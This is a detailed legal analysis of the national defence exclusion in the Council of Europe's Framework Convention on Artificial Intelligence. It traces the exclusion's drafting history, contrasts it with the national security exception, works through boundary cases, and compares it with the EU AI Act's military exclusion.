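# The National Defence Exclusion in the Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence

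## The convention and how its defence exclusion was negotiated

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (CETS 225, hereafter "the convention") is the first binding international treaty on artificial intelligence (AI). Its full title also names human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, founded in 1949, is a human rights organisation in Strasbourg with 46 member states and is separate from the European Union. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds all its members. The Council's Committee of Ministers, where the member governments sit, adopted the AI convention on 17 May 2024, and signing began in Vilnius on 5 September.

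Each party to the convention, meaning a state or the EU once it has ratified, must see to it that activities involving AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The duty runs through a system's whole life, from planning and data collection to retirement. The convention creates no new human rights. In the Explanatory Report, the official commentary on the text, the Council of Europe (2024) describes the aim as applying obligations that parties already have to a new technology. Parties have a good deal of freedom over the means: they can pass a new law, rely on an old one or issue administrative guidance. (The commentary helps in reading the treaty but is not an authoritative interpretation of it.)

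Article 3(4) of the convention reads, "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." Negotiators worked on this exclusion from 2022 to 2024, and for some months in 2023 the working draft had no defence exclusion.

### What Article 3 covers and leaves out

Article 3(1) of the convention sets out who must comply. Public authorities and private actors working on their behalf, for instance under a government contract, must apply the convention in full. The duty is looser for other private actors. Each party must "address risks and impacts" from these actors' use of AI, and must file a declaration stating whether it will apply the convention's principles to them directly or take other measures.

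Article 3 then sets out three exceptions. Under Article 3(2), a party may choose not to apply the convention to AI activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and its own democratic institutions. Article 3(3) excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could itself interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Article 3(4) excludes national defence. It is the shortest of the three and the only one without a condition. Defence lies outside the convention whether or not a party wants it to.

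### Status in late 2026

The convention was not in force in October 2026, when the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 during a session of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). The other twenty have only signed it, so its obligations do not yet bind them.

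Under the final clauses, five signatories must ratify the convention, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member, so at least four more ratifications are needed. Canada's delegation has told the negotiating committee that its internal procedures are under way, according to a Council of Europe meeting report. Canada is not a member either, so if it ratified, the remaining three ratifications would all have to come from member states.

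Fifteen of the signatories are Council of Europe member states, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The others are the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. No EU country has signed in its own name. The EU, Norway and Ukraine have attached declarations about private actors or territory. None of the declarations mentions national defence, though Ukraine's refers to Russia's armed aggression to explain why the convention will not apply in occupied areas.

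### The negotiating committee

Work on a treaty began in an ad hoc committee, CAHAI, which met from 2019 to 2021 and finished with a paper on the possible elements of a legal framework. The Committee of Ministers then gave the drafting to a successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), which started work in 2022 under a Swiss ambassador, Thomas Schneider. All 46 member states belonged to it, according to the policy tracker Digital Watch's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*. The EU also took part, as did eleven non-member states: Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru, Uruguay, the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan, Israel and the Holy See. Another 68 observers came from civil society and industry.

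In September 2022 the CAI set up a Drafting Group to work out the wording and opened it only to potential parties (states and the EU), which excluded most of the observers. Six organisations, including AlgorithmWatch, Fair Trials and the Istanbul Bar Association, wrote to Schneider to object and asked to join the group or at least to sit in without speaking. Four member states supported closer observation, but in January 2023 the committee kept to its decision, according to the Council of Europe's *3rd Plenary Meeting* (2023). It endorsed an arrangement under which observers could comment in the full committee before and after each drafting session and would receive each new text with reasons for the changes.

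In February 2023 Schneider complained about leaks from the committee, some of which had revealed the positions of particular delegations. The Secretariat, the committee's permanent staff, raised the classification of its documents from "restricted" to "confidential". According to the Council of Europe's *4th Plenary Meeting* (2023), Schneider argued that delegates must be able to take a position without being quoted in public. The Secretariat's meeting reports usually attribute views to "some Delegations" rather than to named countries, which limits what anyone can establish about the origins of Article 3(4).

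### From the zero draft to the revision

Schneider proposed the first text, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), on 30 June 2022. Its article on scope applied the convention to the design, development and application of AI systems by public and private actors and, in a separate paragraph, excluded systems "used for purposes related to national defense".

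Defence was outside the convention from the start, but that text had no exclusion for national security. It mentioned national security only in Article 8, among the grounds on which a state could restrict certain procedural rights, such as the right to human review of a decision made with AI. Any such restriction had to be necessary and proportionate.

The CAI took up the draft in September 2022. The Council of Europe's *2nd Plenary Meeting* (2023), the report of that session, explains the defence paragraph more fully than any other CAI meeting report. It records that Schneider and the Secretariat told delegations that the scope "reflects the limitations imposed by the mandate of the Council of Europe". They pointed to Article 1(d) of the Statute, the organisation's 1949 founding treaty, which puts national defence outside the organisation's remit. They added that the limit would not weaken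 the protection people already had under international human rights law.

In response, some delegations asked about the terms "military matters" and "national defence". Their confusion is understandable, because the presentation treated national defence as one example of "military matters", whereas the Statute and the draft article mention only national defence. The Secretariat noted that it and Schneider had responded to delegations' comments in general, but it recorded no answer to these questions.

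The EU did not yet have a negotiating mandate. Its delegation explained that until it got one, the European Commission and EU governments could ask questions but could not take an official position on the draft. Since 27 of the Council of Europe's 46 members are also in the EU, more than half of the member states heard the case for the exclusion without being free to give an official view on it. By January 2023 the EU had authorised the Commission to negotiate on matters within the Union's exclusive competence.

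That same month Schneider circulated a reworked text, the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It had a new definition of AI, a new order of chapters, and a scope clause tied to contexts that involve human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The defence exclusion moved to Article 4(3), but its wording did not change. The article on restrictions no longer named national security and referred more loosely to "a legitimate public interest".

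### The draft without an exclusion

In April 2023, delegations proposed changes to the scope article and raised "various issues relating to national defence and national security", which the Council of Europe's *5th Plenary Meeting* (2023) does not specify. The Drafting Group then rewrote the chapter. At the next session, which ended on 2 June, the committee asked Schneider to prepare a consolidated draft from the discussions and comments so far. The Council of Europe's *6th Plenary Meeting* (2023) lists the issues that delegations raised at that session, and defence is not among them.

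The Council of Europe's resulting *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 7 July, no longer contained the defence exclusion. Article 4 now had one paragraph on AI systems with the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and one on research. The word "defence" remained only in the opening of the chapter on principles such as transparency, accountability and privacy. There the draft allowed a state to restrict the principles in relation to interests that included national security, defence, public safety and health, but only where its domestic law and international obligations already permitted this.

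On a plain reading, this was a large change. For example, the convention would have applied to an AI system that an army uses to select targets under the July text, but not under either zero draft. The state could have restricted the principles on defence grounds, but only as far as existing law allowed. Other duties in the draft, such as the duty to manage risks to human rights, had no defence exception. A government could still have argued that Article 1(d) of the Statute limited the convention whether or not the text repeated the limit.

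In the July draft, the scope article and the opening of the chapter on principles carried an asterisk, which marked them as proposals by the Chair that the committee had yet to discuss. The omission of a defence exclusion should therefore not be read as a decision by states to bring their armed forces in, and the meeting reports give no reason for it. ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023) reports that civil society groups published a joint statement against blanket exemptions for defence and security on 4 July, three days before the draft. That left very little time to change a treaty text, and nothing in the meeting reports connects the statement to the omission.

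### How the exclusion came back

When the full committee discussed the July draft in October 2023, the defence exclusion was on the list of things to restore. Under scope, the Secretariat recorded a "need to reflect the limitations" that followed from Article 1(d) of the Statute "in respect of military matters". The same entry in the Council of Europe's *7th Plenary Meeting* (2023) covers two other disputes, over how far the convention should reach into the private sector and over whether national security called for "exemptions, exceptions or limitations". The phrasing suggests that delegations were still deciding what kind of rule national security needed, while the limit on defence supposedly existed already and only had to be shown in the text.

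The committee finished its second reading in December 2023. The Council of Europe's *8th Plenary Meeting* (2023) contains the Secretariat's long list of points raised at that session, which includes a possible opt-out for the private sector but nothing on defence. The resulting draft, the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) of 18 December, shows that some points were more disputed than others.

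On the private sector and research, negotiators had three options in front of them:

- Option A applied the convention to public and private actors without distinction.
- Option B bound public authorities fully and asked states only to take "appropriate steps" towards applying it to private entities.
- Option C covered everyone in principle but let states deal with private-sector risks "progressively".

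The national security exclusion had four competing versions, which differed on whether it should cover only "essential" security interests, whether to mention foreign intelligence work by name, and whether each state could decide for itself which measures were necessary. Combined with the three options on the private sector, these made twelve possible versions of the article.

Negotiators had a single sentence on national defence, which they would add to whichever option they chose. It excluded activities in the lifecycle of AI systems "used for purposes pertaining to national defence". This was close to the 2022 wording, but used "lifecycle" instead of listing design, development and application.

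The December draft's single wording on national defence was only a proposal, so it is weaker evidence than an agreed text would be. Every provision was still subject to reservations, and delegations returned to national defence in January 2024. In the Council of Europe's *9th Plenary Meeting* (2024), the Secretariat listed their remarks under "the need for a comprehensive scope", together with national security and the private sector. That heading suggests that at least some speakers wanted the convention to cover more. Still, the December draft did not offer the option of including defence, or any other alternative to the exclusion.

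### The words of the Statute

The CAI approved the final draft at its session of 11 to 14 March 2024. Afterwards the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions stated its concerns about the draft's content and how the committee had examined it. The Secretariat noted these concerns in the Council of Europe's *10th Plenary Meeting* (2024) without giving details. On 20 March the ministers' deputies agreed to send the text to the Parliamentary Assembly for an opinion. The Assembly's copy, the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), contains Article 3(4) as the ministers adopted it two months later.

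Some time between 18 December and that March session, the drafters dropped their own formula. The new sentence contained no reference to AI systems, lifecycles or purposes. They took it from Article 1(d) of the Council of Europe's Statute, as paragraph 36 of the Explanatory Report confirms. The two sentences are identical except that the Statute's ends with "the Council of Europe" and the convention's with "this Convention".

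Borrowing the sentence changed the test for exclusion. In all the earlier versions, the test was the purpose for which an AI system was used. In the adopted version, it is whether a matter relates to national defence, which is broader and vaguer. The convention also inherited a phrase written in 1949 to define the scope of an international organisation's work rather than to distinguish between kinds of technology.

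Officials consistently gave the Statute as the reason for the exclusion. Schneider and the Secretariat cited it in September 2022, as did the CAI's report of October 2023. The European Commission (2025) did the same in a proposal to the EU's member governments, which described defence as outside the convention "in line with the Statute". It is debatable whether the Statute required the drafters to write such a clause, and civil society groups contested the point.

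It is harder to establish who first asked for the exclusion. It entered the text in a draft by the Chair, and the Chair and Secretariat defended it. They told the CAI that the zero draft followed most of the ideas in CAHAI's final paper but, according to the Council of Europe's report of that session, did not specify whether the defence clause was among them. The CAI's meeting reports name no state that requested the clause in 2022 or wanted it restored in October 2023. The Secretariat occasionally identified a delegation, as in April 2023, when it recorded that the EU wished to reinstate an article on settling disputes. It never did so on defence, so its reports leave open whether any government pressed for the exclusion or they all took it for granted.

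## What counts as national defence, and how it differs from national security

The convention does not define "national defence" or "national security", although it makes the defence exclusion automatic and the security exception optional. This difference matters most when a government activity could plausibly count as either.

### The two clauses compared

| | National security exception, Article 3(2) | Defence exclusion, Article 3(4) |
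|---|---|---|
| Effect | A party "shall not be required to apply" the convention | The convention does not apply |
| Subject | Activities in the lifecycle of AI systems | "Matters" |
| Required link | "related to the protection of its national security interests" | "relating to national defence" |
| Proviso | The activities respect international law and the party's democratic institutions | None |

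A party that is "not required" to apply the convention to its security services may still do so. Jurić (2024), in *Legal regulation on the use of artificial intelligence for national security purposes*, reads the clause this way but doubts that states would apply it voluntarily. The treaty gives parties no such option for defence. A party can write the convention's principles into its own military law, because Article 22 allows wider protection than the treaty requires, but it would have no obligation to the other parties to do so. Babická and Giacomin, in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, encourage governments to apply the convention to defence as much as possible.

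Official descriptions sometimes omit this distinction. In its proposal to EU governments, the European Commission described AI activities related to national security as "excluded from the scope of the Convention", which is stronger than the wording of Article 3(2). Rotenberg (2025), who took part in the drafting, is more exact in *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy*, writing that parties "will not be required" to apply the convention to national security but that it "will not apply" to defence.

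The exception in Article 3(2) covers a party's protection of "its" own security interests, so a government that runs an AI system purely to protect an ally would have to show that its own security was involved. Article 3(4) does not contain the word "its", which makes it easier to argue that help with an ally's defence falls under the exclusion.

The exception comes "with the understanding that" security activities comply with international law, including human rights law. This proviso could be a condition, so that a party that broke international law would lose the exception, or it could simply restate duties the party already has. Rotenberg writes that parties "will be obliged" to respect these standards, which fits either reading. Jurić thinks the phrase means only that the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR) and other human rights treaties still apply.

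The drafting history supports Jurić's view. In the Council of Europe's December 2023 draft, three of the four options on national security allowed an exception only "if" the activities were consistent with international law. The final text omits both that condition and the limit to "essential" security interests. Under the "if" wording, a surveillance programme could have lost the exception by being unlawful, and the convention would then have applied to it. Under the adopted wording, such a programme would still break other law but would probably remain outside the convention.

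### How far the security exception reaches

According to paragraph 32 of the Explanatory Report, the security exception applies "only if and insofar" as activities relate to the protection of national security interests, regardless of who carries them out. A private company that analyses intercepted messages for a security service can therefore fall under the exception, but the service is not exempt for everything it does.

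The same test applies to dual-use systems, which can serve both civilian and security purposes. They stay under the convention insofar as someone intends to use them for purposes unrelated to national security. For example, a counter-intelligence agency and a city transport authority might use the same facial recognition software. The government could leave the agency's use outside the convention, but not the transport authority's. Because the test depends on intended use, it is difficult to apply when a system built for one purpose ends up serving another.

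The convention also covers ordinary police work, including work on threats to "public security", as long as national security interests are not "at stake". It clearly covers a burglary investigation, for example. An investigation into a suspected terrorist cell is both police work and a national security matter, so a government could reasonably argue that the convention does not apply.

Activities within the exception must still comply with the party's other human rights obligations. According to paragraph 32, any interference with human rights needs a basis in law and must respect the essence of those rights. Where the party's treaties require it, the interference must also be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society.

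In *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023), CINGO, the Council of Europe's conference of international NGOs, asked for the text either to omit national security or to mention it only as a ground for restricting particular rights, as the ECHR does. Under that approach, a security service that used AI to search phone records would remain under the convention, and the government would have to justify each restriction. Article 3(2) instead lets the government exempt that activity from the whole convention, leaving it subject only to other law.

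CINGO also pointed out that the ECHR does not bind countries outside the Council of Europe, such as Canada and Japan. The final text only partly meets this objection, because it refers to "applicable" international law, meaning the obligations each party already has, and these vary by party.

Babická and Giacomin call Article 3(2) a "blanket exemption". That is a little too strong, because paragraph 32 sets limits on the exemption and parties can decline to use it. But they are right that the article departs from the approach of the European Court of Human Rights, which usually asks whether a particular restriction is lawful, necessary and proportionate.

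### What "matters relating to" adds

Paragraph 36 of the Explanatory Report, on defence, is two sentences long. One gives the Statute as the source of the wording, and the other explains that the exclusion does not imply that AI activities relating to national defence fall outside international law. It has no "if and insofar" test and does not mention dual-use systems, police work or private contractors.

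This silence supports two readings. On the broad reading, the drafters limited the security exception but chose not to limit the defence exclusion, so even the civilian use of a dual-use system could fall outside the convention. On the narrow reading, the exclusion needed no limit because such civilian use is not a matter relating to national defence.

The narrow reading is more convincing. Article 3(1) applies the convention to "activities" rather than to whole AI systems, so it makes sense to classify each activity separately. The narrow reading also fits the usual rules of treaty interpretation. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025) explains that these start from the ordinary meaning of the words in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The convention's purpose is to make AI activities fully consistent with human rights, democracy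 and the rule of law, which is a reason not to read an exclusion broadly. However, the narrow reading is an inference, whereas the Explanatory Report explicitly states the equivalent rule for national security.

It also leaves open how close the connection to defence must be. Babická and Giacomin list matters that lie outside the Council of Europe's competence under the Statute: military spending, weaponry, alliances, the conduct of military operations and the political aspects of defence. The list is a useful guide to the phrase's core meaning, but it does not settle whether a soldier's medical records or a barracks' cleaning contract also "relate to" defence. Babická and Giacomin do not treat the list as a limit on Article 3(4), which they describe as an "absolute exemption".

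Jurić finds national security just as hard to define, calling it vague and dependent on each country's laws and institutions. To keep the analysis manageable, Jurić treats national security as protection from non-military threats and leaves military activities aside. This is a sensible working distinction, but neither the convention nor the Explanatory Report adopts it. It also works poorly when soldiers guard a border or a military agency collects intelligence about terrorism.

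Such vagueness lets governments choose whichever label suits them. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, argued that when geopolitical tension is high, a state can define almost anything as relevant to national security. It also quoted Francesca Fanucci, a legal expert at the civil society group ECNL, who said the convention's broad wording and many caveats raised serious questions about its "legal certainty and effective enforceability".

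The public negotiating record does little to clarify what "national defence" means. The Explanatory Report and the published drafts can help with interpretation, but the committee's Secretariat told Stoyanova in April 2025 that states' negotiating positions were not publicly accessible. The campaign group Statewatch has published some governments' comments on the 2022 draft. Beyond these sources, outsiders have little means of checking a government's claim that negotiators shared a particular understanding of the term.

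### The research exemption

Article 3(3) exempts research and development on AI systems not yet available for use, but not testing that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Training a medical model on synthetic data would normally be exempt, but a trial that helped decide real patients' treatment might not be.

Babická and Giacomin object that the exemption prevents an early check on whether a technology respects human rights, and that the convention does not explain how to identify potentially harmful research. The Explanatory Report partly answers the first objection. Once a system becomes available for use, its design and development must in principle also comply with the convention. Developers who ignore human rights during research may therefore have to correct the system before release, when changes could be expensive.

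The research exemption's limit on testing does not apply to national defence. If an army tests a weapon-guidance system in a way that endangers civilians, the test may fall outside the research exemption, but Article 3(4) still excludes it from the Convention as a defence matter.

### Five cases at the boundary

Neither the convention nor the Explanatory Report settles the five cases below, so the answers are inferences from the text, and governments could contest several of them. The answers also compare the adopted text with the earlier drafts, which excluded AI systems "used for purposes" related or pertaining to national defence.

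#### A targeting aid used by an army

The exclusion in Article 3(4) applies to software that an army uses to choose targets, because choosing targets is part of conducting military operations. It still applies if a private company runs the software for the army. Article 3(1) would normally bring a government contractor under the convention, but the subject is still national defence. Whether the exclusion applies is doubtful only if the army uses the software for something else, such as helping police find a missing person. The software would also be excluded under the earlier wording, since selecting military targets is plainly a defence purpose.

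#### A recruitment algorithm in a defence ministry

This case is much less certain. The ministry is a public authority, and the Explanatory Report lists staff recruitment among the uses of AI that could harm human rights. The convention therefore applies unless recruitment is a matter relating to national defence.

Recruiting combat troops is probably a matter "relating to" national defence, because a state cannot organise its defence without deciding who will fight. The link is weaker when a defence ministry hires a civilian accountant. A rejected applicant could argue that the ministry was acting like any other employer, so the convention's rules on discrimination and remedies should apply. The ministry could reply that "relating to" covers everything needed to run the armed forces. The applicant has the better argument, but the phrase is so broad that the outcome is hard to predict.

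The earlier wording would have helped the applicant, because the immediate purpose of software that ranks accountants is to fill a vacancy and its connection to defence is indirect. If the ministry used the software to screen applicants for links to foreign intelligence services, it could also rely on Article 3(2).

#### An intelligence agency's bulk surveillance

Article 3(2) applies to the work of a civilian agency that monitors communications to detect foreign spies or terrorist plots. Its government may leave this work outside the convention but must still comply with other international law. If the agency uses the same system to help police investigate tax fraud, the convention still applies to that use unless national security is also at stake.

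Military intelligence is harder to classify. The US National Security Agency, for example, belongs to the defence department but also works on threats that are not military. A government with such an agency might prefer to rely on Article 3(4), which applies automatically and has no proviso. It would be better to classify each activity by its task. Intercepting an enemy army's radio traffic relates to defence, while monitoring a domestic extremist group relates to security.

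The early drafts would have treated a civilian agency differently. Neither the Council of Europe's 2022 zero draft nor its January 2023 revision excluded national security, so the convention would have covered the agency's bulk surveillance unless it served a defence purpose.

#### A commercial language model with civilian and military customers

Whether the exclusion applies to an AI model with both civilian and military uses depends on the activity. When a company sells its model to hospitals or banks, the state party must address the risks under the convention's rules for private actors. Article 3(4) excludes an army's use of the same model to plan an operation, and probably also excludes work to adapt the model for the army.

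The difficult case is work that serves all customers, such as collecting data and training the original model. If the other customer were a security service, paragraph 32 would keep this work under the convention insofar as the developer also intended the model for civilian purposes, but there is no equivalent statement for defence. The narrow reading of Article 3(4) also keeps the work under the convention, because on that reading general training does not become a defence matter just because an army is one of the eventual customers. A government that favoured the broad reading could disagree.

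In this case the adopted wording may exclude less than the earlier versions, which excluded the design and development of systems "used for purposes" of defence. Unlike the EU AI Act, those versions did not require that use to be exclusive. On a literal reading, a single military customer could have taken the model's whole development outside the convention. The adopted test, based on "matters", makes it easier to separate the military work from the rest.

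#### A military drone lent to border police

The convention probably applies if the police use the drone's AI to detect people crossing a border illegally. The Explanatory Report lists border control among the public-sector activities whose particular features parties may take into account when applying the convention, which implies that the convention covers it. Paragraph 32 also keeps regular law enforcement within scope. The drone's military origin should not matter, because the police are not using it for defence.

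A government that believed a hostile state was sending saboteurs across the border could still invoke national security or even national defence. The case is also harder to classify if soldiers operate the drone or the army keeps the footage for its own planning. The army's later use of the footage might fall under Article 3(4) even if the original police patrol did not.

The earlier wording would probably lead to the same result for an ordinary patrol if "used for purposes" referred to the current use. If it referred to every use of the system, the army's continued use of the same software could have excluded the police patrol too.

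### Who decides

In practice, the government that uses or regulates a system is the first to decide whether it counts as national defence. Article 26 requires each party to have at least one independent body to oversee compliance with the convention. Such a body might question a ministry's claim that its recruitment software is a defence matter, but the ministry could reply that defence lies outside the convention and therefore outside the body's remit. The convention does not resolve this dispute, so the outcome depends largely on the powers that national law gives the oversight body and the courts.

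Even so, a government's own view is not legally final. One option in the Council of Europe's December 2023 draft would have protected security measures that a party "determines are necessary". The adopted text has no such language for security or defence. Article 34 also bars reservations, except one for federal states, so a party cannot widen the defence exclusion for itself by reservation.

If another party disagrees with a classification, Article 29 requires the two to seek a settlement through negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. They could agree to arbitration, but neither can force the other into it. The convention has no court of its own and no procedure for complaints by individuals.

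The parties can also discuss the problem in the Conference of the Parties, a body of their representatives that will begin work once the convention is in force. It can recommend interpretations of legal terms, which could include "national defence". According to the Council of Europe, these recommendations will not be binding, but parties should take them into account in good faith. Stoyanova expects the Conference's work to help with interpretation. Ian Andrew Barber of Global Partners Digital, which observed the negotiations, notes in CircleID's *The World's First Treaty on AI* (2024) that civil society groups may be able to monitor the Conference and contribute to its work.

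However, the Conference may have trouble finding out about disputed classifications. Under Article 24, each party must report on what it has done to apply the convention to public authorities and private actors, but it has no express duty to list the systems it has excluded on security or defence grounds.

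## How the EU AI Act excludes military systems

The EU, the only signatory to have ratified the convention by October 2026, has its own AI law with a separate military exclusion. The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies directly in all 27 member states. It bans some practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems. Most duties apply to providers, which develop AI systems and supply them under their own name, and to deployers, which use them.

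### The "exclusively" test

The exclusion is in Article 2(3). The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which consists of ministers from the EU's member states and is separate from the Council of Europe, adopted the following rules in 2024:

- **EU powers:** The Act does not apply to areas outside the scope of EU law, and it does not affect member states' powers over national security.
- **Supply and use:** The Act does not apply to AI systems "where and in so far" as someone places them on the market, puts them into service or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It makes no difference whether an army or a private contractor does so.
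- **Output from abroad:** The Act normally covers a foreign company if customers in the EU use its system's output. It does not if the system itself is not on the market or in service in the EU and customers there use the output exclusively for the same three purposes.

Under the rule on output, a Canadian firm could run image-analysis software in Canada and send the results to a European army without having to comply with the Act.

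The Act treats supply and use separately, so a system can be covered when a company sells it but excluded when an army uses it. Whether the sale is covered depends largely on the provider's own documents, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose by the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A company that advertised a drone detector to both armies and airports would find it hard to argue that its purpose was exclusively military, even if only armies had bought it.

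The European Commission's plain-language summary, *Scope and objectives*, describes the exempt systems as those "exclusively designed for" military purposes. This is misleading, because the adopted test concerns supply and use rather than design. If an army uses a commercial translation tool to read captured documents, that use is outside the Act even though the tool was not designed for war.

Article 2(3) mentions only "AI systems", whereas the Act's exclusions for research mention "AI systems or AI models". This could matter because the Act places separate duties on providers of general-purpose models, on which developers build many different applications. Read literally, the rule on supply and use would not exempt a company from those duties even if it supplied such a model only to armies. The company could still argue that supplying armies lies outside EU law altogether, so the effect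 of the omission is unclear.

### Systems with more than one use

Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, covers systems that have both military and other uses. If someone uses a military system for another purpose, even temporarily, the Act applies, and they must make sure the system complies. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), they must check this before the new use begins.

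A provider that supplies a system for both military and civilian purposes from the start must comply with the Act, but the Act does not apply when armed forces use that system for defence. The same is true when an army uses a purely civilian product for defence, with or without modifications.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. They use the Court's case law to explain "national security", which includes protecting the state's essential functions and preventing terrorism but not road safety or the administration of justice. They contain no similar explanation of "military" or "defence".

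While the Act was under negotiation, ECNL (2022) asked whether an army had a "military purpose" when it used remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, on a peacekeeping, conflict-prevention or humanitarian mission. Recital 24 partly answers this by listing humanitarian purposes among those that bring a military system under the Act. It does not mention peacekeeping or conflict prevention, so an army could argue that those missions remain military.

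### Why the Act leaves defence out

Recital 24 bases the defence exclusion partly on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. It also cites the fact that national and common EU defence policy are subject to public international law, which it describes as "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force and other military activities. The recital bases the national security exclusion on Article 4(2) as well, and on the operational needs of security work and the national rules that apply to it.

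The argument from international law rests on a judgement about which rules suit military AI best, not on a limit to the EU's powers. The EU has a role in defence, and the recital refers to the common defence policy in the EU treaties. The Council of Europe, by contrast, cited a limit on its powers in its own Statute.

### From the 2021 proposal to the final text

The Commission's April 2021 proposal excluded AI systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. A recital tied this exclusion to uses that fell under the EU's Common Foreign and Security Policy. The scope article did not expressly exclude national security.

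Eighteen member states sent written comments on the early articles. Slovenia, which then chaired the Council's meetings, drafted a compromise in November 2021. This draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), added national security to the exclusion and replaced the reference to foreign policy with the argument from international law. It also made clear that the Act would apply to a military system if someone used it for another purpose.

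SCL's *Council of the EU adopts position on Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that the Council of the EU's negotiating position of December 2022 explicitly excluded national security, defence and military purposes. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* says "a number of Member States" wanted these exemptions. The public record contains less about who wanted the convention's defence exclusion.

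Parliament and the Council reached an informal agreement on 9 December 2023. The final military exclusion no longer mentions development and depends instead on the purpose for which a system is supplied or used. This change has limited effect because Article 2(8) separately excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions.

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council of the EU revised the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It amended other paragraphs of Article 2, on product safety law and data protection, but left Article 2(3) unchanged.

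### Did the two exclusions influence each other?

The two negotiations overlapped. According to European Sources Online, Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024, during the CAI's final session on the convention. The Council of the EU approved it on 21 May, four days after the Committee of Ministers adopted the convention. The governments of all 27 EU states and the Commission took part in both negotiations.

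There is no direct evidence that either exclusion influenced the other. The Commission's proposal came 14 months before the convention's zero draft, so Schneider could have borrowed the idea. But he and the Secretariat justified the clause by citing the Statute, which is also the source of its final wording.

The two texts are more alike on national security. The Explanatory Report's "only if and insofar" test closely resembles the opening of the AI Act's recital 24, "If, and insofar as", and both apply regardless of the type of organisation involved. Negotiators may have carried this language from one text to the other. The Explanatory Report has no such test for defence.

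### The two instruments compared

| | AI Act | Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for excluding defence | EU treaties and a preference for international law | The Statute |
| Test for defence | Exclusive purpose of supply or use | Whether a matter relates to national defence |
| National security | In the same clause as defence, and excluded automatically | In a separate clause, and each party may choose |
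| Dual use | Recital 24 covers both defence and national security | The Explanatory Report covers national security only |

The Act applies to the provider of any AI system with at least one civilian purpose, even if armed forces also buy the system.

The Act is less clear about a defence ministry's office work. The Commission uses the developer of a CV-screening tool as an example of a provider with duties under the Act. That developer must comply if it sells the tool to banks as well as to a defence ministry. But the Act, like the convention, leaves it uncertain whether the ministry's use of the tool to hire an accountant counts as defence.

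The Act's exclusion for national security is broader than the convention's. It applies automatically and has no conditions about human rights or democratic institutions. But governments in the EU face a court with binding powers, which the convention lacks. According to Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*, the Court of Justice has long interpreted security exceptions to EU law strictly. In a 2020 ruling that the Commission's guidelines quote, the court held that a state cannot escape EU law merely because it adopted a measure to protect national security.

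### An army's surveillance system in police hands

Suppose a company builds a camera system with live facial recognition to help an army guard its bases, and supplies it only to the army. The EU AI Act does not apply because the system's purpose is exclusively military, and the Convention does not apply because guarding a base is a matter relating to national defence.

The police then borrow the system to look for suspects in a railway station. This use brings it under the AI Act, and the police, rather than the company, must make sure that it complies. Since February 2025, the Act has also prohibited police from using live facial recognition in publicly accessible places except to search for particular victims, to prevent specific threats such as a terrorist attack, or to find people suspected of certain offences. Even for these purposes, they need a basis in national law, an assessment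 of the effects on fundamental rights, and prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority.

If the police instead searched recorded footage some time later, the ban on live identification would not apply. The system would still be high-risk, but the Digital Omnibus postponed the main requirements for this kind of high-risk system until 2 December 2027.

If the company had offered the system to both the army and the police from the start, it would have had to comply with the Act as a provider. If an intelligence agency borrowed the system to gather intelligence, the agency's use would be outside the Act. Counter-terrorism is harder to classify because the guidelines keep police work within the Act, including preventing threats to public security, but the Court's definition of national security includes preventing terrorism.

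Once the convention is in force and binds the state, it would also apply to the police at the station, because they are a public authority and are not using the system for defence. The state would need measures on transparency, privacy and risk management, and an effective way for people affected by the system to complain. It would have to consider whether any uses called for a ban, but the convention does not prohibit live facial recognition. The convention leaves the state to decide how to divide responsibility between the police and the company.

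The convention and the AI Act both cover the police's use of AI and exclude the army's, but the AI Act sets much more specific rules for the police. The United Kingdom is outside the EU, so its police would have only the convention's more general requirements to consider, and only if the country ratified it.

### How the EU connects the two

When it ratified the convention in May 2026, the EU declared that it would apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors through the AI Act. The declaration, reproduced in the Dutch Treaty Database, adds that other EU laws may contribute. Companies in the EU therefore follow the AI Act and other EU law rather than a separate set of rules from the convention, so in practice the "exclusively" test largely determines which military suppliers have to comply.

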